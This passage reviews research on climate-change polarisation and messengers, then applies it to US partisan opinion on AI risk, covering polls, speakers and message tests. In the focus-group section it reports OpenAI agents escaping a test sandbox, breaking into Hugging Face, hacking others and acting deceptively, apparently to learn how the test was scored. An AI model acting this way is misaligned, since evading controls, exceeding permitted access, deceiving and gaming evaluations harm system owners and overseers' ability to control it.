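George Marshall, who founded the British charity Climate Outreach, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*. He thinks 25% is a great deal of attention for people who are wrong. He also objects to counting articles as if all had equal influence, because a confident speaker with a good story will persuade more people than a nervous scientist who adds caveats to everything. A count of news articles would miss most of what deniers say on conservative talk radio. One professional denier told Marshall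 that he and his allies were on it day and night while environmentalists were writing reports nobody would read.

Marshall concedes that environmentalists, his own side, tied climate change to social justice and other progressive causes and took little interest in what conservatives cared about. His main complaint is that Merkley and Stecula oversimplify cause and effect, since politicians influence the media and the public but also respond to both.

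The two sides are partly answering different questions. Merkley and Stecula ask whose statements voters heard, and voters mostly heard politicians. But donors and companies can affect voters indirectly. Dunlap and colleagues cite research showing that a Koch-led network of wealthy donors pushed Republican candidates towards very conservative positions. If a company pays a think tank to write an argument and a senator repeats it on television, a study of news coverage will record it as a politician's statement.

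Companies also had an audience inclined to agree with them. Egan and Mullin note that Republican voters are concentrated in places and jobs that depend on carbon-intensive industries, and that the usual remedies for climate change involve taxes and regulation, which conservatives already disliked. Some Republicans might have resisted climate policy regardless of what leaders or lobbyists said.

The years from 2008 to 2010 can't settle the dispute, because every explanation predicts the fall in Republican acceptance. A Democratic president was promoting a climate bill, Republican leaders were opposing it, Tea Party groups were campaigning and the economy was in recession. Later years don't distinguish the explanations well either. In the 2015–2016 Congress, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counted 182 members who denied or questioned human-caused warming, all of them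 Republicans. A later count found 123, according to The Daily Climate's *Many congressional Republicans still deny climate science*. Yet Republican voters have become more sceptical since 2016. Either outright denial by members of Congress matters less than the party's general opposition to climate policy, or other voices matter more.

### How long accurate coverage changes minds

These histories suggest that what people hear over many years matters, but they can't isolate the effect of any one kind of content. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, tested such effects by surveying the same Americans four times and randomly varying the climate coverage they saw. The final survey had 2,898 participants.

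Immediately after people read articles about climate science, their beliefs were more accurate and they were more supportive of government action, even if they were Republicans or rejected human-caused climate change. The articles had these effects without an identity-matched speaker, but both effects faded over the later surveys.

Sceptical opinion articles weakened the effects further. According to *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, a release from IDDP, the George Washington University institute that funded the study, these articles nearly eliminated the benefits of the science coverage. This supports Marshall's point that sceptics can have a large influence without dominating the news.

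News stories about the parties fighting over climate change did not have the same effect. This fits poorly with Merkley and Stecula's argument, since such stories are full of Democrats demanding action and should have provoked Republicans. One possible explanation is that by the time of the study everybody knew where the parties stood, so readers learned nothing from another story about their disagreement. In the 1990s the same story might have been news to them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a campaign faces today than of how the parties first divided.

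Suppose a hypothetical campaign repeats a message every week, each message raises acceptance by three points, and half of any accumulated gain fades each week. If the gains add up, acceptance will settle at six points above its starting level just after each message and three points above it just before the next. Four weeks after the last message, less than half a point will remain. Such a campaign could sustain the gain only by paying for advertisements indefinitely, and sceptical commentary would raise the cost.

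Most studies of matched messengers measured opinion once, soon after the message, so they could find a real advantage for a Republican speaker that disappears within weeks. Nyhan, Porter and Wood tested the content of coverage, not the identity of speakers. Their study therefore doesn't rule out that people remember a message longer when it comes from someone on their own side, but a campaign would need to test this before relying on it.

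### Few Republicans to recruit

Repetition is harder because few Republican politicians are willing to make the case, and Bob Inglis's career helps to explain why. In 2009 he introduced a bill to tax carbon, return the revenue through cuts to other taxes and apply the same carbon tax to imports. The following year, after 12 years in Congress, he lost the Republican primary runoff to Trey Gowdy by 71% to 29%, as he told the Carnegie Council (2017).

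He had other problems besides climate change. Fox News reported that his challengers attacked him for supporting the 2008 bank bailouts, and that he had angered activists by telling them to turn off the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. He had also opposed President Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq. His position on climate change could have decided the result alone only if it lost him about 21 percentage points of the vote, and nobody appears to have measured its effect.

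Inglis himself thinks his position on climate change did him the most damage. "The most enduring heresy was just saying that climate change was real," he said in an interview quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. He told The Washington Times (2015) that other Republicans then avoided being photographed with him. Their willingness to speak about climate change depends more on why they believe he lost than on why he actually lost, because a congressman who thinks the issue ended Inglis's career has a strong reason to keep quiet.

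The defeat also shows voters influencing leaders. Primary voters removed a congressman who disagreed with them and chose someone closer to their views. When Republican politicians and voters both become more sceptical, some of the agreement comes from this kind of selection, which makes it even harder to tell who followed whom.

Egan and Mullin found that both parties once had members of Congress who regularly voted against their party on climate change, but such members are now extremely rare. A larger group of Republicans accepts some of the science. In 2024, the 82-member Conservative Climate Caucus in the House acknowledged man-made climate change but saw fossil fuels as a "major part" of reducing emissions (Cama 2024, *Vulnerable House Republicans flock to climate caucus*). Democrats and environmental groups accused the caucus of giving cover to Republicans in competitive seats.

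A campaign might still have used these members to tell Republicans that climate change is real, though not to ask them to support a carbon tax. The caucus has since become less useful for this. *House conservative climate group leans into permitting* (Davidson and Cama, 2026) reports that it has been mostly silent in the current Congress and has turned to speeding up permits for energy projects. E&E News' *Where are the climate Republicans?* describes the few Republican lawmakers who still promote renewable energy as increasingly isolated under President Trump.

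That leaves people who no longer need Republican votes. Euronews (2018) counted about a dozen national conservative and libertarian groups that supported action on climate change, along with former cabinet secretaries such as George Shultz and Henry Paulson who favoured a carbon tax. They can speak freely because they have no seat to lose, but they also lack the personal risk that may make a Republican politician convincing. A retired official's opinion is also weak evidence of where the party stands now.

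Campaigners may find more speakers if they ask them to support a narrower goal. Egan and Mullin cite Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, who committed billions of dollars to flood protection and wetlands while blocking policies to cut emissions and avoiding any mention of climate change. A politician like him could be a credible advocate for flood defences, but he would not help a campaign that wants Republicans to accept climate science or limit emissions.

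If Republicans are persuasive on climate change because they are surprising, each one may be more persuasive when few others agree. But the strongest evidence for the influence of party leaders, from Tesler and from Van Boven and colleagues, involves many leaders moving in the same direction. New Climate Voices could pay to put four speakers in front of Republican voters for a month, but it did not control what the president, other Republican politicians or conservative broadcasters told those voters before and afterwards.

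## Who is warning about AI and how far the parties have divided

Campaigners recruited Republicans, evangelicals and generals to talk about climate change because most conservatives doubted it was a serious problem. AI has no comparable group of doubters so far. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, Republicans were nearly as likely as Democrats to call AI dangerous, and majorities of both wanted more regulation. The parties disagree more about whether to trust the government and the companies that build AI.

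### Concern about AI

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2021, 31% of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By June 2025, that share had risen to 51%, while the Republican share had fallen nine points in two years to 50% (Anderson and Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). A year later, 52% of all Americans were more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026).

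Many Democrats and Republicans also believe that AI could be catastrophic. In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI will threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

Two polls from September 2026 put the total higher. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A person who puts the chance at only 2% could reasonably say yes to either question. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI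 itself threatening humans.

Four other surveys help show how much the gap between the parties depends on the question. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults, most of whom had answered the same questions four months earlier. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

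| Statement | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life makes me more concerned than excited | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 points |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
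| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 points |
| I am more concerned than excited about AI's growth | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61% | 52% | 9 points |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The last row is the exception. This is more likely because the speed of AI development has become a policy question on which President Donald Trump has taken a side than because the parties have started to divide over AI more broadly. A Republican can think AI is dangerous and still agree with Trump that slowing down would help China. The last row does come from the most recent survey, but the Annenberg survey found a seven-point gap over AI's impact in the spring of 2026 and a five-point gap in the summer, so the split shows no sign of widening.

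Even a 22-point partisan gap is small compared with the 62-point gap over whether humans are the main cause of global warming. Most Republicans already believe that AI is risky, so few of them would need a campaigner to convince them.

### Support for regulation

In the summer of 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The 22-point gap has a margin of error of about seven points. Some of the gap probably reflects loyalty to the president, because respondents were judging the government's record, and a Republican who wants strict rules may hesitate to say that a Republican administration has done too little.

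A question about regulation in general produced a smaller gap. In the Massachusetts poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. Eichen and colleagues say the parties are "of one mind", partly because party made no significant difference once they adjusted for ideology, age and other characteristics. But ideology and party overlap so heavily that adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties, and a campaigner would still encounter the 12-point gap.

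The AI Policy Institute found the smallest gaps. Among its respondents, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation. 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it.

Those results probably overstate how firmly people agree. The institute recruited people from opt-in web panels, and some of its questions were hard to disagree with. One was whether the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Another combined two claims, that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, so a person who accepted only one of them had no good answer. The poll is good evidence that few Republicans object to AI safety rules in principle. It is weaker evidence of how many would support a particular bill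 after hearing the president attack it.

The institute's poll included about 340 Republicans. If it included a similar number of Democrats, the margin of error on most gaps between the parties would be eight to ten points, and only the largest gap would clearly differ from zero. That gap was over restricting exports of AI software and hardware to America's adversaries, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported.

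Other polls also find that China divides the parties more than safety does. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but they differ more over competition with other countries and environmental harm. In the Politico poll that Goddard cites, Americans split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

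Few people who voted for Trump in 2024 want an unregulated AI industry. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, found that 13% of them wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow, although "broad principles" could mean very little regulation.

### Trust in government and in AI companies

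Opinions have changed most on whom to trust. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence, from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

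Republicans were 16 points more doubtful about the government under President Biden, and Democrats were 13 points more doubtful under President Trump. This reversal probably has little to do with AI, because confidence in the military changed with the presidency in much the same way. The pattern could reverse again in 2029.

The change in views of companies is harder to explain by who is president, since an election doesn't change who runs them. In the annual Axios Harris Poll reputation survey, Republicans and Democrats scored OpenAI within one point of each other in 2024. Republicans now score it 12 points higher than Democrats do, and the gap between the parties has also grown for Nvidia, Meta and X (Axios, 2026).

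Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of one point. It had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. This suggests that people judge companies partly by how close they seem to the president. But one company is weak evidence, and the gap might also be small because people on both sides feel less strongly about a less familiar brand.

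Republicans view AI companies more favourably than Democrats do, but more than half of Republicans still have little or no confidence that the companies will behave responsibly. A speaker who criticises the industry should therefore find a willing audience in both parties.

### What party leaders have said and done

The Trump administration has presented AI mainly as a race that the United States must win. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety", and explained that he had come to talk about opportunity. The administration later removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that by the autumn of 2026, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for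 a slowdown, and Trump was resisting it because of China.

Republicans have not united behind Trump on AI regulation. In 2025 his tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have denied federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure to states that passed them. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

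The Senate vote was a rare defeat for the industry, but the 99 senators could have opposed the moratorium for reasons other than fear of a catastrophe, such as protecting children online or believing that states should make their own laws. Voters also lean against a moratorium. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

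Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has gone further than most of his colleagues in trying to regulate AI. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to a federal programme that tests for dangers including loss of control. The following month they introduced another that would ban AI companions for children. Unlike Bob Inglis on climate change, Hawley holds a position that most Republican voters share, so he is taking a smaller risk.

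Voters have also moved against the president's position on data centres. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. The Republican rise of 15 points has a margin of error of about eight points. Republican opposition grew despite four months of presidential enthusiasm for AI, perhaps because a nearby data centre affects people's bills and surroundings in a way that climate science does not.

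Neither party has a settled reputation on AI. In September 2026, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, according to Labow. In July, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy, while the Democrats had a 14-point advantage on the environment (Pew Research Center, 2026). Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage on AI, also in September, but it polled voters, while Labow's figures are for all adults.

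Loyalty to a party's own candidate still affects answers about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but it suggests that opinions could divide quickly if voters came to see AI regulation as a contest between the parties' leaders.

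AI was already an election issue before the November 2026 midterms. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres featured prominently in major races. But voters can't tell where each party stands on dangerous AI from an argument over where to build a data centre. If Congress passes an AI bill that Trump opposes, Republican voters will get a much clearer cue than they have had so far.

### What makes a new issue partisan

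In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how AI becomes a partisan issue in state legislatures. They surveyed 129 legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced four episodes in which states passed laws regulating AI between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can divide legislators by party: how a bill defines the problem, what tool it uses, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into.

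Idaho's 2019 law on software that assesses defendants before trial is an example of the first of these. The original bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias. A Republican opponent denied that the alleged racial bias existed, and others doubted that anyone could carry out the test. The sponsor, also a Republican, dropped the requirement and argued instead that people should be able to see inside a "black box". The Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

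In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. The amendment changed both the problem the law addressed and the policy tool it used, so we can't tell which change caused the opposition.

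Two Colorado laws suggest that party divisions also depend on who speaks. In 2021 a bill on AI in insurance pricing set insurers and chambers of commerce against civil rights and consumer groups. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes after six academics supported it and only two industry witnesses opposed it. The academics' support may not explain the difference, because the second bill dealt with the police and schools rather than private business, and the companies that opposed it had little lobbying experience.

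A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union, a group that conservatives often distrust, also seems to have helped in Idaho. The witness described a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in decisions about Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. This interested legislators who had opposed the bill. They may have cared more about a concrete local failure than about who described it.

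In the survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as voices worth hearing on AI. On AI's ethical and social implications, both parties ranked academic researchers second on average out of seven kinds of sources. These researchers have a better starting point than climate scientists have with conservatives, although climate scientists may have had similar standing before climate change became partisan.

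The survey is too small to establish agreement between the parties. Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, and about 43 of the 129 respondents were Democrats. The margin of error on a party gap is about 18 points for a yes-or-no question, so a large difference could exist even where Jacobson and colleagues report no significant one. They did find a clear difference on formal government regulation, which 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans chose. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight or none.

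The risk of losing control of AI fits the pattern of problems that both parties can take up, because it is new and neither party has a history with it. The usual remedies fit much less well, because mandatory testing, licences and bans on certain systems are all formal regulation. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on light measures may be a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks down when legislators consider stronger ones. But none of their cases involved catastrophic risk, and a Republican who dislikes rules for insurers might accept them for a technology he thinks could kill people.

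Campaigners can influence which policy area people connect with AI. If they present it as an environmental problem, people will probably divide over it as they have over climate change. Presenting it as a matter of national security might appeal to Republicans, but it also invites the reply that the real danger is falling behind China.

### Speakers who resemble the climate messengers

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely. Its signers include several people whom conservatives might recognise as their own, among them Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. New Climate Voices had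 nobody with a comparable following on the right.

Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. He resembles the retired general in the climate advertisements, but he publicly criticised Trump in 2020, so some Republicans who admire the military may not admire him. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed as well, so a Republican who sees the whole list will find opponents on it as well as allies.

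A signature doesn't show what a person fears most. The statement mentions people losing their economic role, freedom, dignity and control, along with threats to national security and possible extinction, and someone could sign because of any one of these. A campaign that presents every signer as expecting extinction would be claiming more than their signatures show.

Evangelical leaders have been more specific. In a May 2025 letter to Trump, the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez supported rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Both men have had friendly relations with Trump, so they share a party as well as a faith with many white evangelicals, whereas Katharine Hayhoe shared only a faith with the students at Dallas Baptist.

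Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is the obvious counterpart to *Laudato si'*. It is mainly about protecting the human person in an age of AI, a much broader concern than the risk of catastrophe. The table sorts the speakers by their main warning.

| Speaker | Climate counterpart | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez | Katharine Hayhoe | AI that nobody can control |
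| Josh Hawley | Bob Inglis | Loss of control in one bill, harm to children in another |
| Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck | None in the experiments | Superintelligence, for any of several reasons |
| Mike Mullen | Ron Keys | Superintelligence, for any of several reasons |
| Pope Leo XIV | Pope Francis | Human dignity |

The subject of a warning matters because people can accept one warning about AI and ignore another. A Republican who hears Hawley talk about chatbots and children may come to support age limits without becoming any more worried about superintelligence. A campaign therefore can't assume that all his listeners will be receptive to warnings about extinction.

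The company leaders calling for a slowdown share no identity with Republican voters, but they might persuade people because they appear to be arguing against their own financial interest. In Petty and colleagues' experiment, readers trusted a writer more when he did the same. Listeners may be less impressed if they suspect that a company wants rules to hold back its rivals or is advertising how powerful its products are.

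## Tests of different speakers in messages about AI risk

No published experiment appears to have attributed the same warning about catastrophic AI risk to speakers from different parties, faiths or professions. Researchers have compared sources for a message about AI's environmental impact. A few other studies changed the speaker and the argument at the same time, or hid the speakers' names.

Few people have studied how the choice of speaker affects messages about AI risk. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund, the British research group Social Change Lab wrote that "virtually no empirical research" existed on mobilising people around AI governance. It proposed experiments that would vary the harm people read about, not the speaker. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a climate communications specialist, describes a search through directories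 of AI organisations, one of which listed more than 340. The search found nobody training doctors, religious figures or other trusted non-experts to talk to sceptical adults about AI.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) measured support for a moratorium on AI after telling some participants that the Republican or the Democratic Party had used AI deceptively. The parties were the subject of the message, not its source, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of partisan speakers. A Republican who reads that Democrats are deceiving voters with AI may support a moratorium regardless of who delivers the message.

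### A scientist or a news article

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans from the paid-survey website Prolific to five groups. Two groups read that AI could reduce energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and two read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The two groups given each message read nearly identical texts, but one text credited its facts to a scientific source and the other to a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

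Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The positive text raised the average rating, compared with reading nothing, by 20.4 points when attributed to a scientist and 20.7 when attributed to a news article. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points with the scientist and 30.4 with the news article. Changing the source therefore changed the effect by about two points at most.

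The result for regulation is less certain. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 7.6 points when it cited a scientist. The average gain across both sources was 5.4 points, which implies a gain of about 3.3 with the news article. That difference of about four points could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error is about six points, judging from the published p-values. But citing a scientist could also have doubled the text's effect on support for regulation.

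Brodeur and colleagues found only one statistically significant difference between the sources. The positive text made people keener on AI-enabled fridges when it cited a scientific study. They measured 14 beliefs, policy views and intentions after two different texts, so about one such result would be expected by chance. They write in their discussion that the messenger generally did have an effect, but this contradicts the rest of the paper, and the sentence is probably missing a "not".

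This was a weak test of whether speakers matter. The texts named no individual, and the news article reported scientists' findings, so someone who distrusts scientists had the same reason to doubt both versions. The two sources differed far less than a Republican and a Democratic senator warning about extinction would. The questionnaire also didn't ask about party, so the results can't show a matching effect.

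### Company leaders and the break-in at Hugging Face

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is more relevant to the question of who should warn about catastrophe. The research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, the first on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show their reaction to each part.

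The script began with current problems such as job losses and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation. In the first round, the reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, more details emerged about how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Engagious replaced the three leaders' warnings with an account of an OpenAI model escaping its "sandbox" (a closed-off test environment), hacking others and acting deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified. The new script worked with men and women of both ideologies, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed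 implausible to them.

The first round is evidence against the idea that company leaders persuade everyone by appearing to argue against their own financial interest. It also shows that general trust can be a poor predictor of persuasion. Republicans are more confident than Democrats that AI companies will behave responsibly, yet conservatives dismissed the companies' leaders. Perhaps people who already distrust the companies more readily believe that the companies are building something dangerous.

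Musk had more in common with conservatives than Altman or Amodei did because he campaigned for Trump in 2024. But the script cited all three men together, so the groups can't show whether conservatives would have listened to Musk alone.

The improvement in the second round doesn't show that speakers are unimportant, because neither round tested the same text with different speakers. One script described what three people feared, and the other described something that had happened. Neither round included a politician, pastor or general whom conservatives might have seen as one of their own. Conservatives might have found the Hugging Face story at least as convincing if a Republican senator had told it.

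Engagious made other changes too. The first script claimed that AI makes people dumber, and this failed because users didn't think it was happening to them. The second script's claim that AI is dehumanising scored much better. The second script also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and participants mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in response. Participants heard whichever script was used in the round they attended and were not randomly assigned to one.

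The firm doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the work. Suppose each round had 20 conservatives, and the number who found the case for catastrophic risk convincing rose from 8 to 14. That 30-point gain would have a margin of error of about 29 points, before allowing for how people in a focus group influence one another.

Campaigners who use the Hugging Face story should also be careful about what motives they attribute to the agents. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can get around the controls on them, but not that these agents wanted to hurt people.

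Campaigners who only want regulation may not need to persuade people that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives were more receptive to these specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy.

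### Five statements without names

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) compared public statements by Pope Leo XIV, Josh Hawley and three advocates of AI development: Altman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has publicly opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws. The table shows the share of voters who agreed with each statement.

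| Source of the statement | Main point | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and undermines America | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will improve lives by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created | 32% |

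Toscano and Stone showed people the statements without the speakers' names. The Institute for Family Studies' own summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, reports the results by speaker without mentioning that the names were removed. A reader could easily conclude that voters trust a pope or a senator more than an investor, but the survey measured only how much voters liked the words.

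Adding the names wouldn't have solved the problem, because each speaker said something different. Few people would object to the Pope's request that AI reflect justice and reverence for life, while Andreessen's claim is easier to disagree with. The statements appeared without names, so the 28-point gap between them came entirely from the text.

Because the speakers' names were hidden, these results are a useful baseline for agreement when no source is given. Researchers could show Hawley's statement to a new sample and randomly add his name to half the copies. With 6,200 people, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3.5 points in overall agreement. If the sample were half Republicans and half Democrats, they would have the same chance of detecting a matching effect of about seven points.

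Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised experiment about political candidates. Each respondent considered either a Republican or a Democratic candidate who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Respondents said whether the position made them more or less likely to support the candidate.

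Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who wanted AI companies to be liable. In the 17 states where Trump did best, his voters reacted badly to Republican candidates who wanted to limit state regulation. Although people are poor at predicting their own votes, these results suggest that a Republican who criticises AI companies has less to fear than Bob Inglis did when he called for climate action. But the experiment did not test how a politician affects support for a position, and none of the positions concerned catastrophic risk.

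### News outlets and their audiences

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes an older study that compared real news items about AI and human extinction. It consisted of seven surveys in April 2023, each testing a different item on 50 Americans. Before and after reading or watching the item, participants named events that might cause human extinction in the next century. Awareness of AI as a possible cause rose among 52% of those who saw an item from The Economist, 48% for CNN and about 30% for Fox News.

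The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist and CNN, compared with an average of about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in text and speaker, and with 50 people in each survey, the 18-point gap between CNN and Fox News has a margin of error of about 19 points.

The participants came from Prolific, whose members lean left. According to a comment on *Paper Summary*, a post about the Observatory's previous study, 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A conservative audience might have trusted Fox News more than CNN and responded accordingly, so this evidence gives a campaign aimed at Republicans no reason to avoid Fox News.

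Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rose by 11 points after a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down the development of advanced AI. It rose by about 4 points after another Time article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, so the outlet was clearly not all that mattered.

### Whom people trust on AI safety

Surveys can at least show which speakers people say they would listen to. The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The sources respondents trusted most for guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at universities and non-profit organisations, international bodies and independent technology journalists.

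One in five people trusted nobody. That share was 29% among conservatives, 31% among Republican women and 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Bryson Gillette does not give a full breakdown of trusted sources by party. Some of the people most open to a warning about AI may therefore be the least willing to accept it on anyone's authority. This distrust may help explain why the conservatives in the focus groups responded to an event after dismissing three famous names.

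A more recent poll, Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), found a similar order of trust. In it, 54% of Americans trusted independent scientists a lot or somewhat to make decisions about AI, compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted AI company CEOs a lot, and 34% didn't trust them at all.

People who use AI several times a day trusted an AI company's chief executive's judgement on AI regulation more than their member of Congress's, by 44% to 34%. Among all adults, Congress led by 34% to 26%. The heavy users made up 18% of the sample, about 270 people, so their ten-point preference for chief executives has a margin of error of just over ten points and could be due to chance. If it is real, heavy use may matter more than party when the speaker is a company leader.

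Scientists are also a risky choice of speaker for some audiences. Eom and colleagues note that Republicans and Democrats differ over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes research in which people trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists, and people in both parties were anxious about AI. Members of both parties may therefore doubt an AI scientist, even one who shares their party.

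### Concrete harms and extinction

Many communicators think the choice of harm matters more than the choice of speaker. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. A parent can imagine a chatbot harming a child much more easily than an AI taking over the world.

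One study tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also measures which messages people prefer when forced to choose, not how much each one changes their minds, so a warning about extinction could persuade many people and still rank last.

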